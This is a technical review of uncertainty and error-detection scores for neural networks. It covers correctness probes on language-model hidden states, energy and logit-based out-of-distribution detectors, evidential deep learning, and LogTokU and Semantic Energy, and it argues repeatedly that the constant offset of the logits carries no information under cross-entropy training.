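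In a synthetic test with 64-dimensional vectors, a full quadratic probe was rewritten for each of 20 random changes of coordinates, and its scores matched the originals to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe limited to the same 50 products of coordinates in the new system did far worse than predicting the average.

A probe that is unaffected by a constant added to all the logits can still be too simple to recover a property. When the property was whether two hidden yes/no values were equal, linear probes scored 50.1%, no better than chance, while quadratic probes scored 100%. So when a linear probe finds no sign of correctness, a quadratic probe might still find one.

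A probe retrained after a change of coordinates may perform differently. Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates of data from a small language model, Pythia-70M, 20 times and retrained several probes after each change. The linear probes averaged an AUROC of 96.9%, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points across the changes, while a small neural network averaged 84.8%, with a standard deviation of nearly 19 points. Even a linear probe may change slightly, because the usual penalty on large weights depends on the coordinates.

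### The case of one fixed network

Lee and Kondor argue that equivalent networks matter even to someone monitoring a single deployed model whose weights never change, because fixing the weights doesn't make the coordinates part of the information being represented. This is a good argument about what a network represents, but it has less force for a developer who only wants to predict that network's errors. The developer could use ten selected entries of the hidden state, or even the offset, provided they predicted errors on new questions.

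If a developer subtracts w̄ from every unembedding row to reduce rounding errors, the offset is always zero, so a detector based on it stops working. A probe on the hidden state works exactly as before because the edit doesn't change the hidden state.

The theorem covers only the final hidden state, and Lee and Kondor note that earlier layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries. Probes for correctness often work best on middle to later layers, so the theorem doesn't establish which kind of probe is right for those layers.

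### How well probes detect errors

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained logistic-regression probes to detect wrong answers from four language models on ten datasets. The results depended greatly on which token they probed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the informative token is at "Hartford" rather than at the end of the sentence. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, sentences that test gender stereotypes (Winobias), and mathematics problems.

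| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability among the answer's key tokens | 74% | 57% | 75% |
| Probe at the last generated token | 71% | 82% | 74% |
| Probe at the last key token of the answer | 85% | 92% | 92% |

The probes didn't always score highest. On trivia questions with the base version of Mistral-7B, the lowest probability, which requires no training, scored 85%, while the probe at the last key token scored 84%.

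Orgad and colleagues also tested scores that they label "logits", though they describe these in their appendix as built from log-probabilities or probabilities. The scores are probably raw logits, because the lowest log-probability and the lowest probability would rank answers identically, yet the reported results for "logits" and probabilities often differ by several points. If so, using raw logits brought no consistent benefit. For the two base models, the lowest probability did better than the lowest "logit" by 3 to 7 points on trivia, mathematics and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. For the instruction-tuned models, the results were mixed.

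A probe could succeed by picking up surface features of the text, such as its length, but these features predicted correctness poorly in one test. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used 7,227 trivia questions, where a model gave an answer and could then change it. A classifier using 202 surface features predicted whether the second answer was correct with an AUROC of only 58.5%.

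Orgad and colleagues found a clearer gap between an answer's output probability and its chance of being correct. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual ways of choosing an answer. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the right answer. For these questions, the hidden states helped identify a correct answer that the model rarely gave.

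### Moving a probe to new questions

These probes transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. The lowest-logit score, which needs no training, usually did as well as the probes or better. They also counted an AUROC of 40% as 60%, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, so even a useless probe would average slightly above 50%. Most of the probes' AUROCs were above 50%, but for these reasons that is only weak evidence that a model has a general internal sign of truth.

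Probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one. A probe trained on trivia may be poor at detecting errors in mathematics, so it should be trained on labeled examples of the kind of question it will be used on.

A probe that ranks new answers well may still give the wrong probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. Suppose a probe was trained on questions that the model answered correctly 60% of the time, and we apply it to harder questions, where the model is right 30% of the time. If the probe's inputs have the same distribution as before for right answers, and likewise for wrong ones, every score is too high by about 1.25, the difference between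 the two log-odds. A score of 0.5 should then mean a probability of 0.32 rather than 0.62. The probe's zero point depends on the questions used to train it, so correcting it for new questions requires some labelled answers to them.

### What hidden states add to probabilities

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compared four places to look for signs of error, from the inside of the model outwards: the outputs of individual components, the hidden state, the token probabilities, and the meanings of sampled answers. Each can be computed from the one before, with some loss of information. The step from hidden states to probabilities loses the common shift of the logits and the hidden state's length, which normalisation removes before the logits are computed.

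To measure the losses, they trained classifiers to predict which answers were correct. They started with features from 20 sampled answers, then added features from one inner level at a time. The table shows the classifiers' AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models on two sets of factual questions.

| Features | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA |
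|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 87.1% | 88.2% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| Token probabilities added | 88.4% | 89.4% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| Hidden states added | 90.8% | 89.9% | 96.5% | 90.7% |
| Component outputs added | 91.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 91.3% |

Adding hidden states raised the AUROC of the instruction-tuned Qwen model by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 3.6 on PopQA. In the other seven combinations of model and dataset, which include a base model and a multiple-choice test, it changed the AUROC by less than one point. On the open-ended questions, hidden states helped most with the model's confident errors.

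The final hidden state determines the offset, so any information the offset adds to the probabilities should already be included in these gains. The gains are small in most of these cases, so the offset should add little. This limit is only approximate, because a classifier trained on limited data might make better use of one helpful number than of the thousands of hidden-state entries that determine it.

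Liang and colleagues then split the last token's hidden state into two parts, one along the directions that affect the logits most and one along the rest. The second part predicted correctness well by itself but added almost nothing to the first. This suggests that most of the useful information lies in the directions that affect the logits most. It doesn't show whether the offset contributes, because a long mean vector in an uncentred unembedding matrix would count as one of those directions. Centring the matrix before splitting the hidden state would remove that ambiguity.

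## Maximum logit and energy scores in image classifiers

The oldest evidence that raw logits contain useful information comes from image classifiers. These networks also end in softmax, but over a fixed list of classes instead of a vocabulary. A network whose only classes are "cat", "dog" and "fish" must still give them probabilities that add up to one when shown a picture of a house number, and it often gives one class nearly all the probability. Researchers therefore look for scores that separate familiar images, meaning those like the training images, from unfamiliar ones, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Familiarity is closer to evidence strength than to the chance of being correct, since a classifier can also be wrong about familiar images.

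### Three scores

Three scores are common in this work. The maximum probability is the largest softmax output, and the maximum logit is the largest entry of the logit vector. The energy score is minus the log-sum-exp:

E(z) = −LSE(z).

Familiar images are supposed to have low energy. Researchers usually report the negative energy, which is the log-sum-exp of the logits, so that a high value indicates a familiar image for all three scores.

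Since a log-probability is a logit minus the log-sum-exp,

log(maximum probability) = maximum logit − LSE(z).

The offset cancels in this subtraction, so it affects the maximum logit and the energy but not the maximum probability.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) uses this equation to explain why the maximum probability works poorly for detecting unfamiliar images. Familiar images tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher log-sum-exp than unfamiliar ones, so subtracting the log-sum-exp from the maximum logit removes much of the difference between the two groups.

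However, the subtraction removes more than the offset. When one class has nearly all the probability, the log-sum-exp almost equals the maximum logit, so the result is close to zero no matter how far the top logit is above the others. The full list of probabilities still preserves that distance, but the score loses it by keeping only the largest probability.

### The experiments of 2020

Liu and colleagues illustrated their argument with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared its outputs for one image from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The maximum probability was 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

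A classifier with an offset of exactly zero could produce the same numbers, so the pair doesn't show that softmax has destroyed information. With centred logits, the log-sum-exp is minus the mean log-probability. It is 11.19 if nine classes have a probability of about 4 in a million each, leaving the top class with 0.99996, which rounds to 1.0. It is about 7.11 if the top class has 0.99, the runner-up has 0.008 and the other eight share 0.002. The gap between the two energies could therefore come entirely from small probabilities that rounding hides.

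In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifier, a WideResNet, on six sets of unfamiliar images. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured the percentage of unfamiliar images it also accepted. In the table, a better score has a lower false-acceptance rate and a higher AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones.

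| Unfamiliar images | False acceptances, maximum probability | False acceptances, energy | AUROC, maximum probability | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 31% | 8% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 52% | 28% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 56% | 34% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 59% | 40% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 48% | 36% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
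| Textures | 59% | 53% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| Average | 51% | 33% | 90.9% | 91.9% |

The energy score reduced false acceptances on every set, but it raised the average AUROC by only one point and lowered the AUROC for house numbers and textures. With a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the average false-acceptance rate fell from 80% to 74%.

### What training does to the energy

Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training gives the energy its meaning, because cross-entropy lowers the energy of the training images. We can check this for a small gradient step of size η taken directly on the logits. If t is the correct class, the step changes the log-sum-exp by approximately

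η × (p_t − sum of p_i²).

The squares of the toy model's probabilities, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, sum to 0.54. If "cat" is correct, the log-sum-exp rises by 0.16η, so the energy falls, as claimed. If "dog" is correct, the log-sum-exp falls by 0.34η, so the energy rises. The first case becomes typical as training makes the correct class the most probable one.

A gradient step on the logits doesn't change their mean, or offset, because the cross-entropy gradient sums to zero across classes. Raising the offset on familiar images therefore doesn't lower the loss. The step changes the log-sum-exp only by changing KL(u||p), the divergence between the uniform distribution u and the softmax output p.

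There is also reason to expect small offsets in many image classifiers, because developers often train them by gradient descent with weight decay. Kunin and colleagues showed that this training shrinks the mean row of the last weight matrix exponentially. If the offset is close to zero for every image, the probabilities almost determine the energy score, and its advantage over the maximum probability would come from using the whole distribution.

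### Scores that leave the offset out

Generalised entropy, or GEN, uses only the probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a 2025 comparison of detection scores, defines it as the sum of

p_i^γ × (1 − p_i)^γ

over the most probable classes, where γ is between 0 and 1. A low sum indicates a familiar image. A small γ gives unlikely classes a large influence. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.87 and one with a probability of 0.001 still contributes 0.50.

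Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed another such score, LogitGap, which is the average difference between the largest logit and the others. They criticise softmax for ignoring the absolute size of the logits, yet their own score ignores the offset too. With K classes,

LogitGap = K/(K − 1) × (maximum logit − mean logit).

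In the toy model, the top logit is 1.26 and 1.95 above the others, so LogitGap, the average of these gaps, is 1.605. This is 3/2 times the top centred logit of 1.07, which is also the largest clr entry. Ranking images by LogitGap over all classes therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their largest clr entry. In practice, Liang and colleagues usually include only the highest-scoring fifth of the classes, because the remaining logits mostly add noise.

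The table compares the scores on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, applied to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The figures are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images for the ResNet and three for CLIP.

| Score | Depends on offset? | ResNet-50, false acceptances | ResNet-50, AUROC | CLIP, false acceptances | CLIP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
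| Maximum probability | No | 37% | 89.8% | 79% | 77.2% |
| Maximum logit | Yes | 48% | 89.9% | 77% | 77.0% |
| Energy | Yes | 48% | 90.0% | 82% | 74.8% |
| GEN | No | 41% | 90.3% | not reported | not reported |
| LogitGap | No | 35% | 90.6% | 75% | 79.2% |

LogitGap, which does not use the offset, did best on both classifiers. Energy produced more false acceptances than the maximum probability. This is the reverse of the 2020 result, although the ResNet-50 was also trained on CIFAR-10.

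These results show that good detection doesn't require the offset, but they don't measure how much the offset adds, because the scores also weight the classes differently. Liang and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They report that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar mean logits and differ mainly in how far the top logit stands above the rest. A direct test would compute the energy twice for the same classifier, from raw and centred logits, and compare the error rates.

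*TriScore* (2026) corrects logits by subtracting each class's average logit over a set of familiar images. This subtracts the same vector from every image's logits, so any difference in offset between two images remains.

Graph networks, which classify nodes in a network, such as papers linked by citations, provide a less direct test. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) treats the free constant as a source of error. Its method averages each node's energy with those of its neighbours, so one extreme offset can spoil the scores around it. The method adds a training penalty on variation in the sum of a node's logits, which is the offset multiplied by the number of classes, and another on variation in the length of the logit vector.

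On a network of Twitch users, AUROC was 90% with both penalties, 86% with the length penalty alone and 65% with the sum penalty alone. Levelling the offset therefore helped only when combined with the length penalty. These results don't settle whether the offset is useful, because the sum penalty acted only on familiar nodes. An unfamiliar node could still have an unusual offset, which would be easier to detect once the familiar nodes had similar offsets.

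In *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view and treat energy's sensitivity to the constant as an advantage. They prove that if an unfamiliar node's logits all fall by the same amount, the energy changes but the entropy doesn't. The proof doesn't show that real unfamiliar nodes behave this way. Their detector performed well, but they also trained it with a loss that separates the energies of familiar and unfamiliar nodes, and averaging over neighbours raised its AUROC by up to 18 points.

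### Recent benchmarks

None of the simple scores is reliable on harder images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested 14 models trained on ImageNet on three sets of unfamiliar images. Maximum probability, maximum logit, entropy and energy all had average false-acceptance rates above 60%. On one of the sets, a ResNet-50 wrongly accepted 77% of the images using maximum probability and 78% using energy.

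Which score works best also depends on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), maximum probability did best with a ResNet-50d, energy with MobileNetV3 and maximum logit with a Swin Transformer. Even so, *CORE* (2026) found scores based on the classifier's outputs more consistent across architectures than scores based on its internal features.

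Better detection of unfamiliar images doesn't necessarily help to find errors on familiar ones. *VOLTA* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that many detectors that beat the maximum probability at spotting unfamiliar images are worse than it at separating correct from incorrect answers on familiar images. Such a detector would be a worse choice for someone who wants to know the chance that an answer is correct.

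*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) studied that second task with 84 ImageNet classifiers. A system can lower its error rate by answering only when its confidence is high. This failed for one accurate network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, when the system used maximum probability as its measure of confidence. The error rate stayed above 5% however many images the system refused.

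They centred the logits, divided them by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest result as the confidence score. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL could classify 55% of the images with an error rate of 2%. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the score, so anyone with the full list of softmax probabilities could compute it, even though the maximum probability had failed on this network.

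### Training the log-sum-exp to measure density

Cross-entropy leaves the offset free, but developers can choose a loss that gives it a meaning. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, did this with a joint energy-based model, or JEM. It treats the exponentiated logit of class y for an image x as an unnormalised joint density, a measure of how common that image and class are together:

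p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z.

Here Z is a constant shared by all images. Summing over the classes gives the density of the image alone,

log p(x) = LSE(z) − log Z.

In Grathwohl and colleagues' model, adding ten to all the logits of one image raises its log-density by ten but doesn't change its class probabilities. They describe the model as using an extra degree of freedom hidden in the logits.

The formula can be written down for any classifier, but only training makes it a model of real images. JEM therefore adds a second term to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which raises the log-sum-exp of real images and lowers it for images that the model generates. JEM generates each image by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the log-sum-exp, adding a little noise at each step.

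JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. On CIFAR-100 it was almost perfectly calibrated, while an ordinary network with the same architecture was badly overconfident. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images after training on CIFAR-10. The last row is Liu and colleagues' result for an ordinary classifier with no density training.

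| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, log-density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, maximum probability | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 91% | 87% | 78% |

JEM's log-density detected unfamiliar images less well than its own maximum probability, even though training had tied the log-sum-exp to the density of images. An ordinary classifier's energy also did better than the log-density, though the networks differed. If energy scores worked because they measured density, we would expect JEM's log-density to do better than both. JEM is also hard to train. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) reports that JEM's inventors considered instability its most significant flaw.

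Liu and colleagues used a simpler method. They continued training their classifier with a penalty for energy that was too high on familiar images or too low on images from a separate collection of outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, average false acceptances fell from 33% to 3.3%. An earlier method, Outlier Exposure, trains the probabilities on the same outliers to be uniform and cannot constrain the offset. It reached 8.5%, so training the probabilities alone could achieve most of the improvement. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, at 48% for energy training and 58% for Outlier Exposure.

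### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is designed to make the level of a network's outputs represent an amount of evidence. The network predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, instead of a single list. Its parameters are positive numbers α_1, …, α_K, called concentrations. If S is their sum, the average probability of class i is α_i / S, and a larger S packs the distribution more tightly around this average.

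*probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, computes the concentrations as

α_i = exp(z_i) + 1

and measures lack of evidence by the vacuity, K / S. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) replaces the exponential with the logit itself, or zero if the logit is negative. With no evidence for any class, every concentration is 1 and the vacuity is 1.

The toy model's logits give concentrations of 52.9, 15.7 and 8.4 and a vacuity of 3 / 77.1, or 0.04. Subtracting 4 from every logit changes the concentrations to 1.95, 1.27 and 1.14 and the vacuity to 0.69. The average probability of "cat" falls from 0.69 to 0.45, while softmax would give 0.70 both times. Adding a constant to every logit therefore changes the predictions and the loss.

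The loss still doesn't make S a count of relevant examples. One common loss is the expected squared error between the correct answer and a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. Writing m for the average probabilities and y for the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 elsewhere), this equals

sum of (y_i − m_i)² + (1 − sum of m_i²) / (S + 1).

Suppose two classes are equally likely for a certain kind of image, and the network correctly gives m = (0.5, 0.5). The second term is 0.167 when S is 2 and 0.005 when S is 100. A larger S always lowers the loss, however many such images the training set contained.

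*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites general proofs that the distributions minimising such losses put all their weight on a single point. It connects this result with the criticism in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), and recommends the approach as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of what a model doesn't know.

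Developers counter the pull towards a single point with a second term in the loss. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) explains that this term penalises evidence for the wrong classes by removing the evidence for the correct class and comparing what remains with a Dirichlet distribution that has no evidence. Developers choose the term's weight, and the experiments in *probly* used a final weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. Vacuity therefore doesn't directly measure the strength of the evidence, because it depends on this weight as well as on the training images.

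### Energy in prediction sets

A more recent use of energy is to adjust how many classes a classifier returns. In conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method scores how badly each class fits the image and keeps every class whose score is below a cutoff. It uses separate labelled images to find a cutoff that achieves the chosen probability.

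Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, multiply each score by a weight based on the image's energy:

weight = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(β × LSE(z))),

where β is a positive setting. When the log-sum-exp is well above zero, the weight is almost equal to it. A larger weight pushes more classes over the cutoff, so low-energy images get smaller sets and high-energy images get larger ones.

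Their motivating example has the same form as the one from 2020. Two CIFAR-100 images have maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998 but negative energies of 32.49 and 14.08. The classifier labels the first correctly but ranks the correct class 27th for the second. As before, a classifier with centred logits could produce these numbers.

The table shows the average number of classes in a set with a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, for three standard ways of scoring the classes. Actual coverage matched the target with and without the energy weight.

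| Target coverage | APS, without and with energy | RAPS, without and with energy | SAPS, without and with energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.17, 3.16 | 3.13, 3.13 | 2.87, 2.87 |
| 95% | 6.91, 6.49 | 8.17, 6.18 | 7.47, 5.94 |
| 97.5% | 13.29, 11.48 | 16.38, 11.34 | 15.08, 10.73 |
| 99% | 25.79, 22.90 | 30.88, 23.63 | 29.80, 22.90 |

Energy weighting made almost no difference at 90% coverage, but at 99% it reduced the average prediction set by about a fifth to a quarter for RAPS and SAPS. The improvement is useful, but the weighted method depends on the arbitrary constant added to the logits. For the two example images, the first weight is about 2.3 times the second. Adding ten to every logit lowers this ratio to about 1.8, and adding a thousand lowers it to 1.02, so the two images get almost equal weights. Recalibrating the cutoff preserves the coverage guarantee in each case, but the sets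 can change even though every probability stays the same.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues call the energy a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge. Their proof relies on energy being proportional, up to a constant, to the negative logarithm of the density the model implies, but that density is itself defined from the energy. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits, with a different number for each image, could change the implied density by any amount without changing any class probability. The smaller sets are better evidence that energy tracks difficulty, and repeating the experiment with centred logits would show whether the offset helps make the sets smaller.

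## Scores that treat raw logits as evidence in language models

Researchers have applied the idea behind energy scores to language models, using raw logits to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. These scores beat entropy in many published tests. But the tests don't compare them with the same scores computed from centred logits, so they don't show whether the offset explains the improvement.

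### LogTokU

Ma and colleagues argue that normalising the logits discards the strength of the evidence, since in their example 3 encounters with a question give the same probabilities as 3,000. To compute their score, logits-induced token uncertainty (LogTokU), they take the Dirichlet distribution from evidential deep learning but apply it to finished models that had no evidential training.

LogTokU takes the K largest logits, α_1 to α_K, as amounts of evidence. It then computes two numbers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is meant to measure lack of knowledge:

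EU = K / sum of (α_k + 1).

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is meant to measure how evenly the evidence is spread over the candidates. Writing α_0 for the sum of the K logits,

AU = −sum of (α_k / α_0) × (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1)),

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large inputs.

For the logits (20, 18), EU is 2 / (21 + 19), or 0.05. For (30, 28), it is 2 / (31 + 29), or 0.033. The second pair therefore counts as better supported, although softmax gives (0.88, 0.12) for both.

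AU also depends on the offset, because it uses the ratios of the logits rather than their differences. Logits of 20 and 18 become shares of 53% and 47%, which give an AU of 0.679, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two tokens. Adding 10 to both logits raises AU to 0.684.

Subtracting 20 from the first pair gives (0, −2), with the same probabilities. The formula for EU then divides by zero, and a Dirichlet distribution can't have the negative parameter that the second logit implies. The score therefore works only when the logits happen to be well above zero. Hollows measured a median largest logit of −161.4 in the smallest GPT-2, so every value used as evidence would be negative for at least half of its predictions.

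Ma and colleagues sort tokens into four classes by whether AU and EU are high or low, and illustrate the classes with a medical answer by LLaMA-2. Both are high for "Chromium", which the model recommends to diabetes patients, and both are low for the stock phrase "has been". A comma has high AU and low EU, because many other words could have replaced it. The name of a drug that the model has just mentioned has low AU and high EU, which they interpret as a suggestion made without much knowledge.

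They score a whole answer by defining each token's reliability as 1 / (AU × EU) and averaging it over the least reliable tokens. Only tokens with high values of both count as unreliable. This rule fits their motivating example badly, because they place the model's answer about the future of the universe in the class with low AU and high EU, which they count as reliable for question answering.

### Splitting the loss in two

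Ma and colleagues anticipate the objection that cross-entropy ignores a constant added to every logit. They reply that the loss contains a hidden term that restrains the logits. If t is the correct token and S is the sum of (z_j + 1) over the vocabulary, they write the loss as the sum of two parts:

evidential part = −log((z_t + 1) / S)

constrainer = log(z_t + 1) − (z_t + 1) − log S + log(sum of exp(z_j + 1)).

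The first part has the form of a loss used in evidential deep learning and, unlike softmax, changes when all the logits rise by the same amount. They say the second part penalises shifts in the logits during training.

The split is algebraically correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The terms log(z_t + 1) and log S appear in both parts with opposite signs, so they cancel and leave LSE(z) − z_t, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The table shows the two parts when the first of two tokens is correct.

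| Logits | Evidential part | Constrainer | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 18) | 0.644 | −0.517 | 0.127 |
| (30, 28) | 0.660 | −0.533 | 0.127 |

Adding ten to both logits raises the evidential part by 0.016 and lowers the constrainer by the same amount, so the total, which gradient descent minimizes, doesn't change. We could just as well add and subtract a thousand times the mean logit and claim that cross-entropy contains a heavy penalty on the offset. The split also requires logarithms of z_t + 1 and S, which are undefined when these are negative, whereas cross-entropy works for any logits.

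An appendix offers a second argument, in the form of a theorem that the sum of the K largest logits grows with every step of training. The proof assumes that each step changes the logits directly and that the correct token is among the K largest. Under those assumptions, a step of size η raises the sum by

η × (the total probability of the tokens outside the top K).

In the toy model with K = 2, suppose "dog" is correct. The logit of "dog" rises by 0.8η and that of "cat" falls by 0.7η, so their sum rises by 0.1η. The logit of "fish" falls by 0.1η because the gradient sums to zero over the vocabulary. Together, the top two logits therefore rise relative to the rest, while the offset stays the same.

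The theorem is therefore about centred logits, which the probabilities determine. To apply this to the example of 3 and 3,000 encounters, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, a, b, c and d, whose logits all start at zero. In the training text, the answer to the question is a, b or c equally often, and never d. If training acts directly on the logits, they might reach (1, 1, 1, −3) after a few encounters and (2, 2, 2, −6) after many more. With K = 3, EU falls from 0.50 to 0.33, as Ma and colleagues would predict.

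But the probabilities have changed too. The probability of d has fallen from 0.6% to 0.01%, while those of a, b and c have each risen only from 33.1% to 33.3%. The extra experience lowers the probability of the answer that never occurs, and softmax preserves that change. In this idealised case, two models with exactly the same probabilities would also have the same logits.

Real training changes weights that all contexts share, so it can shift the offset. The optimizer, the initial weights, weight decay and penalties such as z-loss could together produce larger logits in familiar contexts. This weaker claim is consistent with the algebra, but it needs evidence from trained models and could be true of some models but not others.

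Ma and colleagues say that LogTokU can't be used on distilled models, which are trained to match a larger model's probabilities, because their logits carry no evidence strength. The gradient in distillation is the difference between two lists of probabilities, so it sums to zero, as it does in ordinary training. If that makes LogTokU unsuitable for distilled models, it seems to make it unsuitable for ordinary models too.

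### Results for LogTokU

The main experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Each model gave its most probable answer, and Ma and colleagues counted the answer as correct if its BLEURT score, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers, exceeded 0.5. They repeated the test using a Llama 3 model to judge correctness. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Probability | Entropy | LogTokU | Entropy, model as judge | LogTokU, model as judge |
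|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 61.39% | 64.30% | 71.78% | 55.34% | 59.07% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 68.38% | 72.53% | 79.78% | 58.95% | 61.91% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 66.38% | 69.06% | 71.83% | 56.26% | 56.70% |
| LLaMA3-3B | 66.71% | 68.64% | 71.03% | 64.76% | 66.16% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 64.78% | 66.50% | 73.63% | 58.33% | 61.10% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 61.15% | 63.96% | 69.67% | 55.26% | 61.04% |

LogTokU beat entropy on all six models under both definitions of correctness. It led by 2.4 to 7.5 points with BLEURT, but the lead was smaller for five of the models when a language model judged the answers.

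The lead also depends on how many tokens are averaged. For LLaMA2-13B, it was 7.3 points when the score used the 25 least reliable tokens, as in the table. When the score used every token of the answer, LogTokU reached 69.08% and entropy 68.76%, a difference of 0.3 points. LogTokU's advantage may therefore come largely from how it treats particular tokens, such as commas.

Reliability combines AU and EU, so these AUROCs don't test EU, the supposed measure of evidence, by itself. A second experiment tested it separately by having models classify the emotions in tweets, where more than one label can be correct, and decide when to risk a second label. A correct second label gained a point and a wrong one could lose a point. With LLaMA2-13B, offering a second label when EU was low gave a normalised score of 86.22%, against 74.87% when the decision was based on entropy. Using EU beat the best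 alternative on all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 points.

This is better evidence that the size of the largest logits is useful. But the alternatives used the top probability or the entropy rather than the probability of the second label, the obvious guide to whether that label is right. Also, the largest logits are high partly because they are far above the average logit, and that gap can already be calculated from the probabilities.

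### Semantic Energy

A later score uses raw logits to catch errors that a model repeats. Semantic entropy, a common way to detect wrong answers, samples several responses to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. If all responses agree, the entropy is zero and the answer counts as reliable, even if it is wrong. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that nearly half of such unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets.

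Their score replaces the entropy with the raw logits of the tokens that the model wrote. For a group of responses with the same meaning, out of n sampled responses,

energy = −(1/n) × sum over the group of (average logit of the response's tokens).

Low energy indicates a reliable answer. If four of five responses agree and their tokens have an average logit of 20, their combined energy is −16. The fifth response, with the same average logit, has an energy of −4. Both agreement and high logits therefore lower the energy.

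The score rewards agreement only when the logits are positive, so even a constant that is the same for every prompt can reverse the ranking. If we subtract 30 from every logit in every context, the average logit becomes −10, the energy of the four agreeing responses becomes 8 and that of the fifth becomes 2. The fifth response now looks more reliable, although the model would write the same text with the same probabilities.

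The table compares the AUROCs of the two methods on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The last column covers only the questions where all the responses agreed.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, all responses agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
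| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

When all the responses agree, semantic entropy is zero for every question, so its AUROC is 50%. Any score that tends to be a little higher for right answers would beat it. The AUROC of 66.7% on CSQA still shows that the raw logits carry some information about repeated errors, which are the hardest to catch by sampling.

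The theory behind the score assumes that a token's exponentiated logit measures its weight among everything that could come next in the real world, and that these weights have the same total at every step. Under that assumption, a higher raw logit does mean a more probable token. But nothing in cross-entropy training enforces the assumption, and adding a constant to all of one context's logits would break it without changing the output probabilities.

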